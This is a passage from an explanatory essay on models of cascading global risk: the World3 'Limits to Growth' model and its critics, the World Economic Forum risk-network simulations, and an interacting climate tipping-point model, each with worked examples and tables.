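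A simplified example shows why this ends growth. Suppose a world has 100 units of industrial capital, 5 of which wear out each year, and every 15 units not needed for mining produce 1 new unit a year. When mining takes 5 units, the other 95 produce about 6.3, so capital grows. When mining takes 60, the other 40 produce about 2.7, too few to replace the 5 that wear out. Capital stops growing when mining takes 25 units. After that, it shrinks every year, and mining needs a growing share of what is left.

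In the standard run, the fall in industry causes farming and health care to decline, since both have come to depend on fertiliser, energy and equipment from factories. Population keeps rising for a while because of its age structure, so a growing number of people share a shrinking supply of food and services. Eventually the death rate rises and population falls.

Meadows and colleagues were interested in the general pattern of growth and collapse, and did not regard this as a forecast for particular years. They compared it to throwing a ball into the air. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but calculating how high it will go takes much better information. They deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs.

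### How relieving one limit exposes another

The world may have more resources than the team assumed in the standard run, so they ran the model again with twice the supply. Industry grows larger before resources become scarce, but it eventually emits more pollution than nature can absorb. Pollution then rises very quickly, harvests fall and the death rate jumps. Even the doubled resources are severely depleted by the end of the run.

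When use is growing exponentially, doubling a supply makes it last much less than twice as long. In the example of 4% growth, a 500-year supply lasts about 78 years, compared with 61 for the 250-year supply. For chromium, Meadows and her colleagues calculated that a discovery doubling the known reserves would extend the period of economic use from 125 years to 145.

The team then added one technical remedy after another, starting in 1975.

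| Assumptions | What stops growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Depletion of resources |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later than without birth control |
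| The same, with both doubled yields and perfect birth control | Land erosion, depletion of resources and pollution together |

Pollution returns in the fifth run because higher yields allow industry to grow so much that its output soon quadruples, which cancels the cut in pollution per unit. Technology extends growth in several of the runs, but the value of each remedy depends on the others. Suppose resource shortages would stop growth after 60 years, pollution after 75 and food shortages after 90. Solving only the resource problem gains 15 years and solving only the pollution problem gains nothing, but solving both gains 30, so assessing the remedies one at a time would miss half the benefit.

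This differs from the excess harm that defines a polycluster. In most of these runs, one limit stops growth before the others take full effect, so the limits partly substitute for one another. In the last run, three crises arrive together and could well compound, but the graphs have no scales, so a reader cannot calculate an interaction term.

Collapse is also avoidable in the model. In the *stabilized world* run, people want two children and have perfect birth control, prefer services to material goods, control pollution, protect farmland and build longer-lasting equipment. Population and industry then level off. This run differs because people deliberately limit growth before scarcity or pollution does.

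### The dispute over data, technology and prices

Much of the early criticism was mistaken. The economy is still growing in 2000 in every run, but Turner found journals, textbooks and a 2002 report from the United Nations Environment Programme claiming that the book had predicted collapse by then. Three economists who reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in 1972 also wrongly wrote that every simulation ended in collapse.

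Nordhaus made a more serious case in 1973 in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He targeted Forrester's World2, although Ugo Bardi, who published a history of the debate in 2011, thinks the attack clearly extended to *The Limits to Growth*. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not based his equations on data. He argued that population in World2 grows faster as living standards rise, whereas in real countries population growth tends to slow as people become richer. He also objected that the model left out technical progress and the replacement of scarce materials by plentiful ones.

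Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had varied one influence on population while holding constant others that change along with it in the full model. The objection about population applies less to World3, where families want fewer children as income rises. The complaint about data still partly applies, because the curve for resource use has some empirical support but the curve for the effect of pollution on health was largely a guess.

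Researchers at the University of Sussex tested World3 itself and reported in *Models of Doom* (1973) that collapse could be postponed indefinitely if technology kept improving in every sector, including resource supply, pollution control and farming. Meadows and colleagues had mostly represented technology as a single large improvement, and this choice strongly affects the results. For example, if industrial output grows by 4% a year and pollution per unit of output is cut once to a quarter of its original level, total pollution returns to its starting level after about 35 years. If pollution per unit falls by 2% every year instead, total pollution takes about 73 years to quadruple. If it falls by 4% every year, total pollution never rises.

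The dispute is therefore about whether technology can keep pace with growth for as long as growth lasts. Meadows and colleagues had some evidence that keeping pace becomes harder. In one American city, the projected cost of cutting sulphur dioxide by 42% and soot and dust by 66% was $7.5 million. Raising the cuts to 48% and 69% increased the projected cost to $26 million. But these figures compare the costs of different standards at one moment. Better equipment might make the same standards cheap twenty years later, and the Sussex group's runs depend on such improvements happening repeatedly.

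The Sussex group and many economists also objected that World3 has no market prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle more and switch to other metals. The rising cost of extraction in World3 has some of the same effect. In the separate calculation for chromium, the team did include rising prices, which led buyers to economise and substitute, and this lengthened the period of use from 95 years to 125. An economist could reply that running out of affordable chromium does little harm if another metal can replace it. The effect of one material's scarcity on the whole economy depends on how easily others can replace it, but World3 combines them all into a single resource.

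In "A Response to Sussex", the MIT team answered that the critics had offered no alternative model and had not specified which technologies and social changes would sustain growth. The first point is weak, because a critic can show that a result depends on an assumption without building another model. The second is fairer, because "technology will improve" is also an assumption, and it can be tested only when someone says what will improve and how fast. In a 1992 revision, the modellers made technology respond to problems as they arose, for example by working towards a desired level of pollution, and concluded that their main findings still held.

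### Comparisons with later data

The modellers had fitted World3 to data from 1900 to 1970, so Turner tested it on world data from 1970 to 2000. He compared the eight published variables with these data under three scenarios: the standard run, the stabilized world, and *comprehensive technology*, the last run in the table above. The figures below show how far each scenario was from the observed value in 2000.

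| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
| Services per person | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
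| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run fits best overall, a respectable result for a world model built in the early 1970s. However, some of the measures are loose. Turner used electricity consumption and literacy to represent services. For pollution he used atmospheric carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million, although the modellers had in mind pollutants such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. He also scaled most of the data to match the model in 1970, so the comparison mainly tests how fast each quantity changed afterwards.

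Rates of change at the end of the period fit less well than the levels. In 2000, resources in the standard run were falling between 1.8 and about 5 times as fast as in the data, depending on how much fossil fuel one assumes the world started with. This discrepancy is important because resource depletion causes the collapse in the standard run.

Turner (2014) updated the comparison after the financial crisis, when people were asking whether the downturn was the start of the predicted decline. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, then compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model. According to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), the model's variables are still population, fertility, mortality, industrial output, food, services, resources and pollution. The data most closely matched two scenarios,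 comprehensive technology and the run with doubled resources. In both, growth stops within about a decade and declines follow, but only the doubled-resources run shows a collapse, caused by pollution.

The best match had therefore changed from a scenario in which resources run short to ones in which pollution causes collapse or the decline is gentler. Turner's 2008 comparison did not include the doubled-resources run, so the difference may come from the choice of scenarios as well as from newer data. Herrington found that the stabilized world fitted worst, but the differences between the scenarios and the data were rarely large, so the ranking is a weak guide to which future is ahead.

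In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to search for the model settings that best matched the data. An unsigned commentary, *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, reports that they varied 35 settings to fit eight data series. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. Nebel and colleagues found the largest relative changes in the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution has an effect, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry.

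This shows that collapse in the model does not depend on the exact settings of 1972. But because it is calibration rather than validation, it provides less independent evidence about the world than Turner's comparison. Recalibration also makes it harder to say what would show the model to be wrong, because growth that continues past a predicted peak will tend to push the peak later in the next update. A series of updates could keep the collapse a few years ahead indefinitely.

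### Why a good fit during growth says little about the turning point

All of these comparisons use data from the period of growth, when the parts of the model that cause the collapse have barely begun to operate. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of the original energy resources remained in 2000. At those levels, extraction still takes only about 5% of industrial capital. The model would match the data up to 2000 equally well whether this share later climbed to 60%, which leads to collapse, or stayed at 5%, which removes the cause of collapse in the standard run.

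The same problem affects pollution. In the model, life expectancy falls by 10% when pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level. Turner's measure, excess carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, had reached only 2.7 times its 1970 level by 2000, so the data provide almost no evidence about the steep part of the curve. The curve also fits carbon dioxide poorly, because 40 times the 1970 excess would mean a concentration of roughly 1,300 parts per million, and serious harm from climate change would begin far below that. If carbon dioxide is the pollutant that matters, the model needs a different curve, which could make the decline come earlier or take another form.

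Turner argues that the fit nevertheless provides some validation, because the parts of World3 are so closely connected that a serious flaw in one would spread and produce visible errors in others. This is a reasonable argument for the relationships that were active between 1970 and 2000, but his own results include a case in which errors cancelled out. The standard run overestimated the birth rate by 15% and the death rate by 40%, yet it got population exactly right. The argument also does not cover relationships that have not yet come into play, because flaws in them would not have produced any errors yet. Turner accepts that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or independent evidence that the thresholds are accurate.

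Researchers could gather such evidence before any collapse by measuring how much capital and energy mining takes as ore grades fall, or how crop yields respond to heat. But two of the most important quantities, non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, are hard to measure. In *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015), Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues calibrated the model to data for 1995 to 2012 and noted that available data do not allow an easy assessment of either.

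The next few years should be more informative about World3's accuracy than the past fifty. An article on the website Resilience dates the start of industrial decline to the mid-2020s and of population decline to the mid-2030s. If industrial output per person keeps rising well into the 2030s while resources stay cheap, the resource collapse of the standard run will look much less plausible. A fall in output would be harder to interpret, because a war or a financial crisis could also cause one.

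### What the model leaves out

World3 has one world population and no countries, so it cannot represent wars or export bans. Meadows and colleagues deliberately ignored "discontinuous events such as wars or epidemics". They argued that this made the model optimistic, because such events could end growth sooner. Omitting disasters does have that effect, but the model also omits some ways people might adapt, which could make it pessimistic, and the two effects may not cancel out.

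World3 also has no banks or debts, so it cannot simulate a loss of confidence spreading as it did in 2008. It represents technology only through separate changes to yields, recycling, pollution and birth control. A modeller could use those settings to represent AI that improves farming or mining, but not AI as a source of danger. In the Cascade Institute's terms, World3 represents stresses but not triggers.

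The most important omission affecting the modeled decline is how people would respond to it. The team assumed that people would keep making choices about families, food and spending as they had during decades of growth. They expected those choices to change greatly once population and income began to fall, but could not say how. They therefore claimed that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ends, and had the least confidence in the decline that follows.

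Earth4All, a project that the Club of Rome and several research institutes presented in 2022, tries to fill some of this gap. Herrington (2022) contributed a paper comparing World3's scenarios with data. The project's own model adds inequality, public spending, well-being and an index of social tension. Tension rises when people's well-being stops improving, and high tension makes it harder for governments to carry out reforms, which can reduce well-being further. This reinforcing loop lets researchers study a society that knows what would help but has become too divided to do it. The strength of the loop is hard to estimate because researchers can count people and tonnes of steel, but have no comparable measure of how many years a given amount of social tension will delay a reform.

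## The World Economic Forum's risk network as a model of cascading failure

World3 leaves out epidemics and financial panics. Boleslaw Szymanski and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute built a model that includes both, along with terrorism, corruption and space debris. They could cover so many risks because they started from expert opinions, which a survey can collect about any risk. Their paper, *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, uses the World Economic Forum's 2013 survey to simulate how one risk can set off another.

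The process has been compared to house fires in a city. Some houses catch fire on their own and others from a burning neighbour, but the time it takes to rebuild a house does not depend on the houses around it.

### From survey scores to probabilities

In the survey, more than 1,000 experts from government, industry and academia scored 50 risks by how likely each was to occur in the next ten years, from 1 (least likely) to 5 (most likely). They also picked up to ten pairs of risks that they thought influenced each other most. Szymanski and colleagues linked two risks if at least one expert had named the pair. This produced 515 links out of 1,225 possible pairs, an average of about 21 links per risk. Each link counts equally, however many experts named the pair. The team also tried giving more weight to pairs that more experts named, but this did not improve the model's fit.

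In any month, each risk is either active or inactive. Write L_i for the average likelihood score of risk i. The model first rescales this score to a number between 0 and 1:

p_i = (L_i − 1) / 4.

It then uses p_i to calculate three monthly probabilities.

- An inactive risk i starts by itself with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^α.
- An active neighbour sets off an inactive risk i with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^β. If the two risks have no link, this probability is zero.
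- An active risk i stays active with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^γ.

The parameters α, β and γ are positive numbers that are the same for all 50 risks. A higher α makes risks start by themselves more often, a higher β makes them spread more easily, and a higher γ makes them last longer. If n neighbours of an inactive risk are active, the chance that it starts for any reason is

1 − (1 − p_i)^(α + nβ).

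The model makes two strong assumptions. First, only the number of active neighbours matters, so a financial collapse and a failed drug policy are equally likely to trigger any risk linked to both. Second, a single score determines how easily a risk starts on its own, how easily other risks trigger it and how long it lasts, although survey respondents rated only how likely it was to occur.

### One month for two linked risks

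*Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) gives the fitted monthly values as α = 0.003038, β = 0.00117 and γ = 3.5561. Suppose risk A has an average score of 4 and risk B a score of 3, so p_A = 0.75 and p_B = 0.5. The two risks are linked, and only A is active this month.

| Event in the next month | Calculation | Probability |
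|---|---|---|
| B starts by itself | 1 − 0.5^0.003038 | 0.21% |
| A sets off B | 1 − 0.5^0.00117 | 0.08% |
| B starts for either reason | 1 − 0.5^0.004208 | 0.29% |
| A stays active | 1 − 0.25^3.5561 | 99.28% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of each possible state of the pair a month later. There is a 98.99% chance that A is still the only active risk, a 0.72% chance that neither is active, a 0.29% chance that both are, and a 0.002% chance that only B is.

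A single link therefore has little effect. If A is active all year, B's chance of starting that year rises from 2.5% to 3.4%. But most risks have many neighbours, and three active neighbours more than double a risk's chance of starting.

One extra point on the survey scale roughly doubles a risk's chance of starting by itself, but makes it last almost 12 times as long. Once active, A lasts 138 months on average and B lasts 12, so A has more time to spread. If A is active and B can start only through A, B has a 10% chance of starting before A ends. If B is active and A can start only through B, the chance is 1.7%. The experts did not say which risk in a pair influenced the other more, so this difference comes entirely from the likelihood scores.

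### Fitting the model to thirteen years of events

To choose α, β and γ, the team needed a record of when each risk had been active. They compiled one from news, magazine and academic articles, websites and Wikipedia, coding every risk as active or inactive in each of the 156 months from 2000 to 2012. This gave them 7,800 entries.

They then used *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed record most probable. In the example, a month in which B started contributes a probability of 0.0029, and a month in which it stayed inactive contributes 0.9971. Multiplying these numbers for every risk and month gives the probability of the whole record. Because the product is tiny, researchers work with its logarithm, which is negative here. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

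| Version | Likelihood scores | Influence between risks | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | From the survey | Only between linked risks | −415.6 |
| Disconnected | From the survey | None | −420.1 |
| Uniform | Same for every risk | Same for every pair | −437.1 |

The difference of 4.5 between the first two versions means the record is about 90 times as probable under the network version. A standard statistical test favours the network version at the 1% significance level, even after allowing for its extra parameter. The survey's likelihood scores improve the fit much more than the links do, since the disconnected version fits better than the uniform one by 17.

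The comparison is evidence that the model fits the record better when risks can influence each other. It is weaker evidence that the experts linked the right pairs of risks, because none of these versions combines the survey's likelihood scores with randomly chosen links. A shared cause could produce the same improvement, since it would also make risks start at about the same time.

Szymanski and colleagues also draw a bolder conclusion, that the experts' scores are a nearly perfect forecast of how often risks occur. They base this on a model without links that treats the rescaled score as a plain ten-year probability and fits almost as well as the best disconnected version. But the survey asked about the next ten years, and the record covers the previous thirteen, so the experts had just lived through the events that their scores appear to predict.

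The record also depends on judgements about what counts as an active risk. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018) relabelled and extended the record using rules they describe in *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*.

| Event or condition | When they coded it as active |
|---|---|
| High unemployment in the United States | The rate is above 7.5% |
| Severe income disparity in the United States | The richest 1% receive more than 20% of income |
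| Failure to adapt to climate change | A disaster such as a hurricane costs more than $1 billion |
| Entrenched corruption | At least one country scores below 10% on a corruption index |
| The "War on Terror" | From the attacks of September 2001 until 2007, when the British government dropped the term |

Each rule is a defensible way to get data, but several use one country to represent the world, and a different threshold could change whether a risk counts as active for years. Some of the figures are annual, so one observation fills twelve monthly entries. The thousands of entries therefore contain far fewer independent observations, and the 1% significance level seems to overstate the strength of the evidence.

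### Which risks dominate the simulations

With the fitted parameters, the team ran a million simulations of 2,200 months each. On average, 13.8 of the 50 risks were active at once, and the number was between 8 and 19 about 80% of the time. The disconnected version averaged 10.75. The difference of about three understates how much the links matter inside the network model, because the team refitted the disconnected version, and its risks start by themselves about 2.5 times as readily, which makes up for the missing neighbours.

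To study cascades, they activated one risk and stopped all risks from starting by themselves, so every later activation had to come from a neighbour. They measured each cascade's size mainly by its duration. The same five risks dominated both kinds of simulation.

| Risk | Share of months active, full model | Share of a cascade's lifetime active |
|---|---|---|
| Severe income disparity | 90% | 83% |
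| Chronic fiscal imbalances | 68% | 53% |
| Rising greenhouse gas emissions | 64% | 46% |
| Water supply crises | 56% | 39% |
| Failure of climate change adaptation | 51% | 35% |

These five also have the highest *contagion potential*, the average number of other risks that a risk would trigger if it were the only one active. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that severe income disparity is the risk most harmful to the system's stability.

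However, the network contributes little to the ranking. Sorting the original survey by likelihood gives the same first four risks in the same order, without a simulation. The fifth most likely risk, the mismanagement of population ageing, falls to eleventh when the links are included. As in the two-risk example, a high score makes a risk last for many years, which gives it time to set off its neighbours. The network is more informative about cyber attacks, which often start by themselves in the model but rarely set off anything else.

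Even a cascade that begins with a water supply crisis has a greater than 1% chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or more than eight centuries. Szymanski and colleagues take this as a sign of how harmful the connections between risks are. The figure is correct for the fitted equations, but it assumes that the scores and links of 2013 stay the same for 800 years and that nobody learns from the crises.

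### How the network changed from 2013 to 2017

The Forum revises its list of risks every year, so researchers can refit the model to each edition. *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) compared the 2013 network with that of 2017, using events up to August 2017.

| | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 50 | 30 |
| Links | 515 | 275 |
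| Share of possible pairs linked | 42% | 63% |
| α, per month | 0.00304 | 0.00528 |
| β, per month | 0.00117 | 0.00303 |
| γ, per month | 3.56 | 2.50 |
| Activations caused by neighbours for each one that starts by itself | 2.69 | 3.07 |

They compared the two networks by their steady states, meaning how often each risk would be active in the long run if nothing in the model changed. Most economic risks became less frequent, which they attributed to the recovery from the 2008 crisis. Illicit trade, large terrorist attacks, involuntary migration, extreme weather and data theft became more frequent.

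Some of these changes are plausible, but the comparison mixes changes in the world with changes in the survey. The lower γ means that a risk with a rescaled score of 0.75 lasts 32 months on average in the 2017 model, compared with 138 in the 2013 model. The average fell because the list had lost many long-lasting problems and the researchers had relabelled the old events to match the new list, not because crises began ending four times as fast.

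Severe income disparity, the most dangerous risk of 2013, disappeared from the list after 2014. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the economic recovery, but that would be a strange reason to drop a risk that is active 90% of the time in the model. The 2014 and 2016 networks are also noticeably less dense than those of 2013, 2015 and 2017. Real connections between risks are unlikely to become sparser and denser in alternate years, so the surveys probably differed.

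The researchers give related risks a common code across editions and refit the parameters each time, which is better than treating the 2013 list as permanent. This lets them follow a risk such as unemployment from year to year. It does not help when a risk is dropped from the list, because the risks connected to it then lose a source of influence and appear safer.

The list is also a poor guide to new technologies. None of the 50 risks in the 2013 list is about AI. The unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology were linked to only two other risks, so in the model that risk almost always starts by itself and rarely affects others. Later editions dropped several such risks, which had not yet occurred. There is no historical data on what a risk that has never been active would set off, so the model's estimate of its influence depends entirely on what the experts imagined.

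### How predictable the process is when its form is known

In the fitted models, neighbouring risks cause about three quarters of all activations. If correct, this is the most important result for anyone deciding whether to treat risks separately. But nobody observes this share directly, because the record gives only the month a risk became active, not whether it started by itself or a neighbour set it off. The share depends on estimating α and β separately from a record of their combined effect.

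Lin and colleagues simulated fires in an artificial city to test how well the parameters can be recovered when the true values are known. The city had large, medium and small houses, with smaller houses packed more closely together. They generated 50 histories of fires for each of seven lengths, from 100 to 6,400 time steps, and estimated the parameters from each history.

The estimates were right on average, and their spread shrank with the square root of the length of the history. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, which for the Forum's network would mean 52 years of records instead of 13. The estimates of α and β were the least accurate, because overestimating α can be offset by underestimating β. This matters less for predicting how many fires will start than for identifying what started them.

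They then tested the risk network itself in a similar way, simulating new histories from the fitted model and estimating the parameters again. Niu and colleagues repeated this for the five editions from 2013 to 2017. After they discarded the worst third of the estimates, the remaining ones were within 20% of the true value for the combined activation parameter and within 12% for the recovery parameter. Szymanski and colleagues had also randomly changed the experts' average scores by up to one standard deviation, which changed the average number of active risks by no more than 3%.

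These tests help address the worry that the results are due to a short record or a few careless experts. But the simulated histories were all generated from the model's own equations, so the tests measure the error that remains when the form of the model is right. The error in the real world could be much larger.

A more demanding test would be to see how well the model fitted to 2000–2012 predicts the risks that became active afterwards. Niu and colleagues had coded events through 2016, but used them to refit the model. They checked the 2013 version against the record from 2000 to 2012, which is again the data used to fit it. The observed number of activations always stayed within 1.82 standard deviations of the network model's average, compared with 2.67 for the version without links. Part of this advantage may also come from the network model's wider spread of outcomes, since the same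 gap then equals fewer standard deviations.

### Checking the experts' links against the news

Hand-coding events is slow, and the links still rest on opinion. In *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports*, Niu, Korniss and Szymanski (2019) tried to reduce both problems by using more than 50,000 short news summaries that Wikipedia volunteers wrote between 2000 and 2014.

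An analyst first chose keywords for each of 29 risks, such as "hurricane" for extreme weather. The tool selected summaries containing those words, the analyst accepted or rejected them, and a classifier then suggested further keywords. The tool filtered out over 80% of the irrelevant summaries. About 2,000 of the 50,000 summaries concerned a global risk. The tool speeds up the coding, but the coding still depends on the analyst, who makes the final judgement.

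The researchers then built a second network from the labelled events. They linked two risks if events involving them belonged to the same news story, such as one hurricane season. The news network has 224 links and the Forum's 2016 network has 170, with 121 links appearing in both.

The news network contains 71% of the experts' links, but it also links more than half of the 406 possible pairs among the 29 risks, so many matches would occur by chance. If its links had been placed at random, about 94 would have matched the Forum's. The actual overlap of 121 is clearly higher, so the experts' choices do contain information, though less than the 71% figure suggests.

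The way events are labeled also accounts for some of the agreement. One summary reports a storm that killed people in Florida, Georgia and the Bahamas. The word "storm" marks it as extreme weather, and its deaths and costs mark it as a failure to adapt to climate change, so the rules connect these two risks whenever a storm does serious damage. Two risks in the same story may also share a cause without either causing the other.

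The researchers' best defence of the links is that experts decide only which risks may influence each other, and the strength of that influence comes from fitting the model to the historical record. If the links had been useless, the fitting could have set β to zero. This fairly answers the charge that the model is nothing but opinion. But because all 515 links share the same β, the fit supports their average strength more than the strength of any particular link. A government that wanted to know whether relieving its debts would prevent a water crisis would need evidence about that link.

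### Why severity does not compound

The Forum's definition of a polycrisis requires the combined impact to exceed the sum of its parts, which this model cannot represent. Each risk is either active or inactive, so a food crisis during a war is no worse than one in peacetime. If we attach a fixed loss to each active risk, the loss from two active risks is exactly the sum of their separate losses. The links can still raise the expected loss through domino effects, which make risks active more often.

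The chance of a risk starting does not compound much either. For risk B in the earlier example, each active neighbour adds about 0.08 percentage points to the monthly chance, which rises from 0.21% with none to 0.45% with three. The model therefore does not represent a state that copes with any two shocks but fails under three.

Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that a risk's size and economic impact vary each time it occurs. They justify treating each risk as either on or off by arguing that systemic risks either cause a breakdown or do not. This treatment was also more practical. They found it hard even to date the beginning and end of most events, and grading the severity of 50 risks every month would have been much harder.

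Some versions of the model tested whether crises could make each other worse by letting a risk's recovery depend on whether its neighbours were active or inactive. The best fit gave this influence a strength of zero, so the final model omits it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that crises prolong one another, because many of the coded durations come from annual statistics or from judgements about when a war or a debt crisis ended.

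The team suggests giving long-lasting and sporadic risks different dynamics, which would help to separate how likely a risk is from how long it lasts. A later paper, *Heuristic assessment of choices for risk network control*, adds outside interventions and replaces the on-off state with a continuous number. That number is the expected value of a risk being active, so it still does not measure severity. The Forum's survey also asked experts to score the impact of each risk, and a modeller could add those scores to the simulation, but each score describes one risk on its own. To represent compounding harm, the modeller would need estimates of how much worse each risk becomes when particular others are active, which the survey did not ask for.

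## Climate tipping points and food trade: simulations built on physical and trade data

The risk network relies on expert judgment because nobody has measured, for example, how strongly income disparity affects water supplies. Researchers who study the climate or the grain trade have better evidence. Ice cores and deep-sea sediments preserve traces of how ice sheets and ocean currents behaved in the past, and governments report how much wheat they sell to one another. Two simulations use such evidence, though both still depend on some numbers chosen by judgment.

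### Four parts of the climate that can tip

A *tipping element* is a large part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, in which change sustains itself once warming passes a threshold. *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming* (Wunderling, Donges and colleagues, 2021) models four tipping elements. One is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth.

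| Element | Why the change sustains itself | Warming at which it tips | Time it takes to tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | Melting lowers the surface into warmer air | 0.8–3.2 °C | 4,900 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Much of it rests on ground below sea level that slopes down inland, so retreat exposes more ice to the ocean | 0.8–5.5 °C | 2,400 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | A weaker current carries less salt north, so less water sinks | 3.5–6.0 °C | 300 years |
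| Amazon rainforest | Fewer trees return less moisture to the air, so less rain falls | 3.5–4.5 °C | 50 years |

The temperatures are global averages above the pre-industrial level, and the times are based on an assumed 4 °C of warming. The team took the ranges from a literature review.

Meltwater from Greenland makes the North Atlantic less salty, which weakens the overturning circulation. A weaker circulation brings less heat north, which cools Greenland and helps preserve its ice. The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets each raise the sea level as they melt, which destabilises the other, and the effect on West Antarctica is larger. A collapse of the circulation would also warm the Southern Hemisphere and move the tropical rain belt south. Some parts of the Amazon would then get less rain and others more, so researchers do not know whether the forest as a whole would become more or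 less stable. They are also unsure how meltwater from West Antarctica would affect the circulation.

### The equation and a two-element example

For one element on its own, the equation is

τ × dx/dt = −x³ + x + c.

Here x is the state of the element, which is −1 in the pre-industrial climate and about +1 after tipping. The number τ sets how slowly the element changes. The terms −x³ + x pull it towards whichever of the two states is nearer, and c is the push from warming. The pull back towards the old state is strongest at x = −0.577, where it equals 0.385 (the square root of 4/27). If c is larger than that, the push overcomes the pull and the element tips.

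Wunderling and colleagues set c to 0.385 × ΔT / T, where ΔT is the warming so far and T is the element's own critical warming. An element therefore tips by itself exactly when ΔT exceeds T. To represent the other elements, they added a second push:

d × Σ (s / 10) × (x_j + 1).

The sum runs over the neighbours j. A neighbour in its pre-industrial state has x_j = −1 and adds nothing, while a fully tipped one has x_j = 1 and adds d × s / 5. The number s gives each link's strength and direction, and is negative if the neighbour has a stabilising effect. The number d scales all the links equally.

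Suppose warming has brought an element to c = 0.30, which is 78% of the way to its threshold. It settles at x = −0.79, somewhat disturbed but stable. If a neighbour then tips, with s = 10 and d = 0.05, it adds 0.10 and raises the total push to 0.40, above the threshold of 0.385. The element drifts slowly past x = −0.577, then moves more quickly and settles at a new stable state at x = 1.16.

Neither the warming nor the neighbour would have tipped the element alone, but together they did, so the interaction term is positive when we count tipped elements. The risk network could not produce this result, because each active neighbour there added about the same small amount to the chance of a crisis.

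The neighbour in effect lowers the threshold by 26% (0.10 divided by 0.385), so an overturning circulation that would have collapsed at 4 °C collapses at just under 3 °C.

The change is also hard to undo. If the neighbour's push disappeared and c went back to 0.30, the element would stay tipped, at x = 1.13, because both states are stable at that value of c. It would return to its untipped state only if c fell below −0.385. In this equation, even cooling the planet to its pre-industrial climate, where c is zero, would not restore a tipped element.

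### What the 3.7 million runs show

The thresholds and links are uncertain, so the team ran the model with many values of each. They combined 81 levels of warming, from 0 to 8 °C, with 51 values of d, from 0 to 1. For each combination, they drew 100 random sets of thresholds and link strengths and tried nine versions of the two unclear links, for a total of about 3.7 million runs.

The team recorded a cascade whenever an extra 0.1 °C of warming tipped two or more elements. Cascades first appear at around 1 °C of warming, and most occur between 1 and 3 °C. They become rarer above 3 °C because most elements have already tipped. The results for warming of up to 2 °C, the upper limit in the Paris Agreement, depend on how large the team allowed d to be.

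| Highest value of d | No tipping | One element tips | Two tip | Three tip | Four tip | All cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 39% | 22% | 21% | 15% | 3% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 26% | 18% | 14% | 2% | 34% |
| 0.50 | 39% | 31% | 15% | 14% | 1% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 42% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 39% | 56% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

At least one element tips in 61% of runs, whatever the limit on d. This figure mostly follows from the temperature ranges used in the model. Below 2 °C, only the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets can pass their own thresholds. If we draw those thresholds evenly from their ranges and ignore the links, Greenland tips in 50% of cases, West Antarctica in 26%, and at least one of them in 63%.

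The same is true of the finding that ice sheets start most cascades. Wunderling and colleagues counted the element with the threshold closest to the current temperature as the initiator. By this rule, Greenland starts up to 65% of cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the overturning circulation 13%. Greenland thus starts 74% of the cascades that begin with an ice sheet. Its threshold is also lower than West Antarctica's in 74% of random draws from the two ranges, before any simulation. When the team added El Niño as a fifth element and did 11 million more runs, Greenland's share of all cascades fell to 40%, although the ice sheets still started the most.

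The links allow tipping to spread from one element to the next. At d = 1, they lower the average threshold by 2.75 °C for the overturning circulation, 1.2 °C for West Antarctica and 0.5 °C for the Amazon. Greenland's threshold tends to rise because a weakened circulation cools Greenland.

For West Antarctica and the circulation, most of this drop happens by d = 0.2. This is because, under the equation, if Greenland tips at 2 °C and the circulation has an average threshold and an average link to Greenland, the circulation also tips once d is about 0.2. Stronger links make little further difference. Above d = 0.35, a melted Greenland with an average link would tip the circulation even without warming.

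About two thirds of the d values in the ensemble are higher than that. Nobody has measured d, and the team chose the range from 0 to 1 so that the links would vary from absent to as important as an element's own dynamics. This is a reasonable way to explore the possibilities, but it makes 39% a poor estimate of the probability of a cascade. The range from 5% to 39% is more informative, though it still assumes that the temperature ranges are right.

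The counting rule has less effect on the results. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of methods, points out that fields differ on whether a cascade requires one event to cause the next. The 0.1 °C rule would count two unlinked ice sheets as a cascade if their thresholds happened to be nearly equal. This would occur below 2 °C in only about 1% of runs, which matters for the 5% in the bottom row but hardly for the 39% in the top row.

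### How later work revised the model

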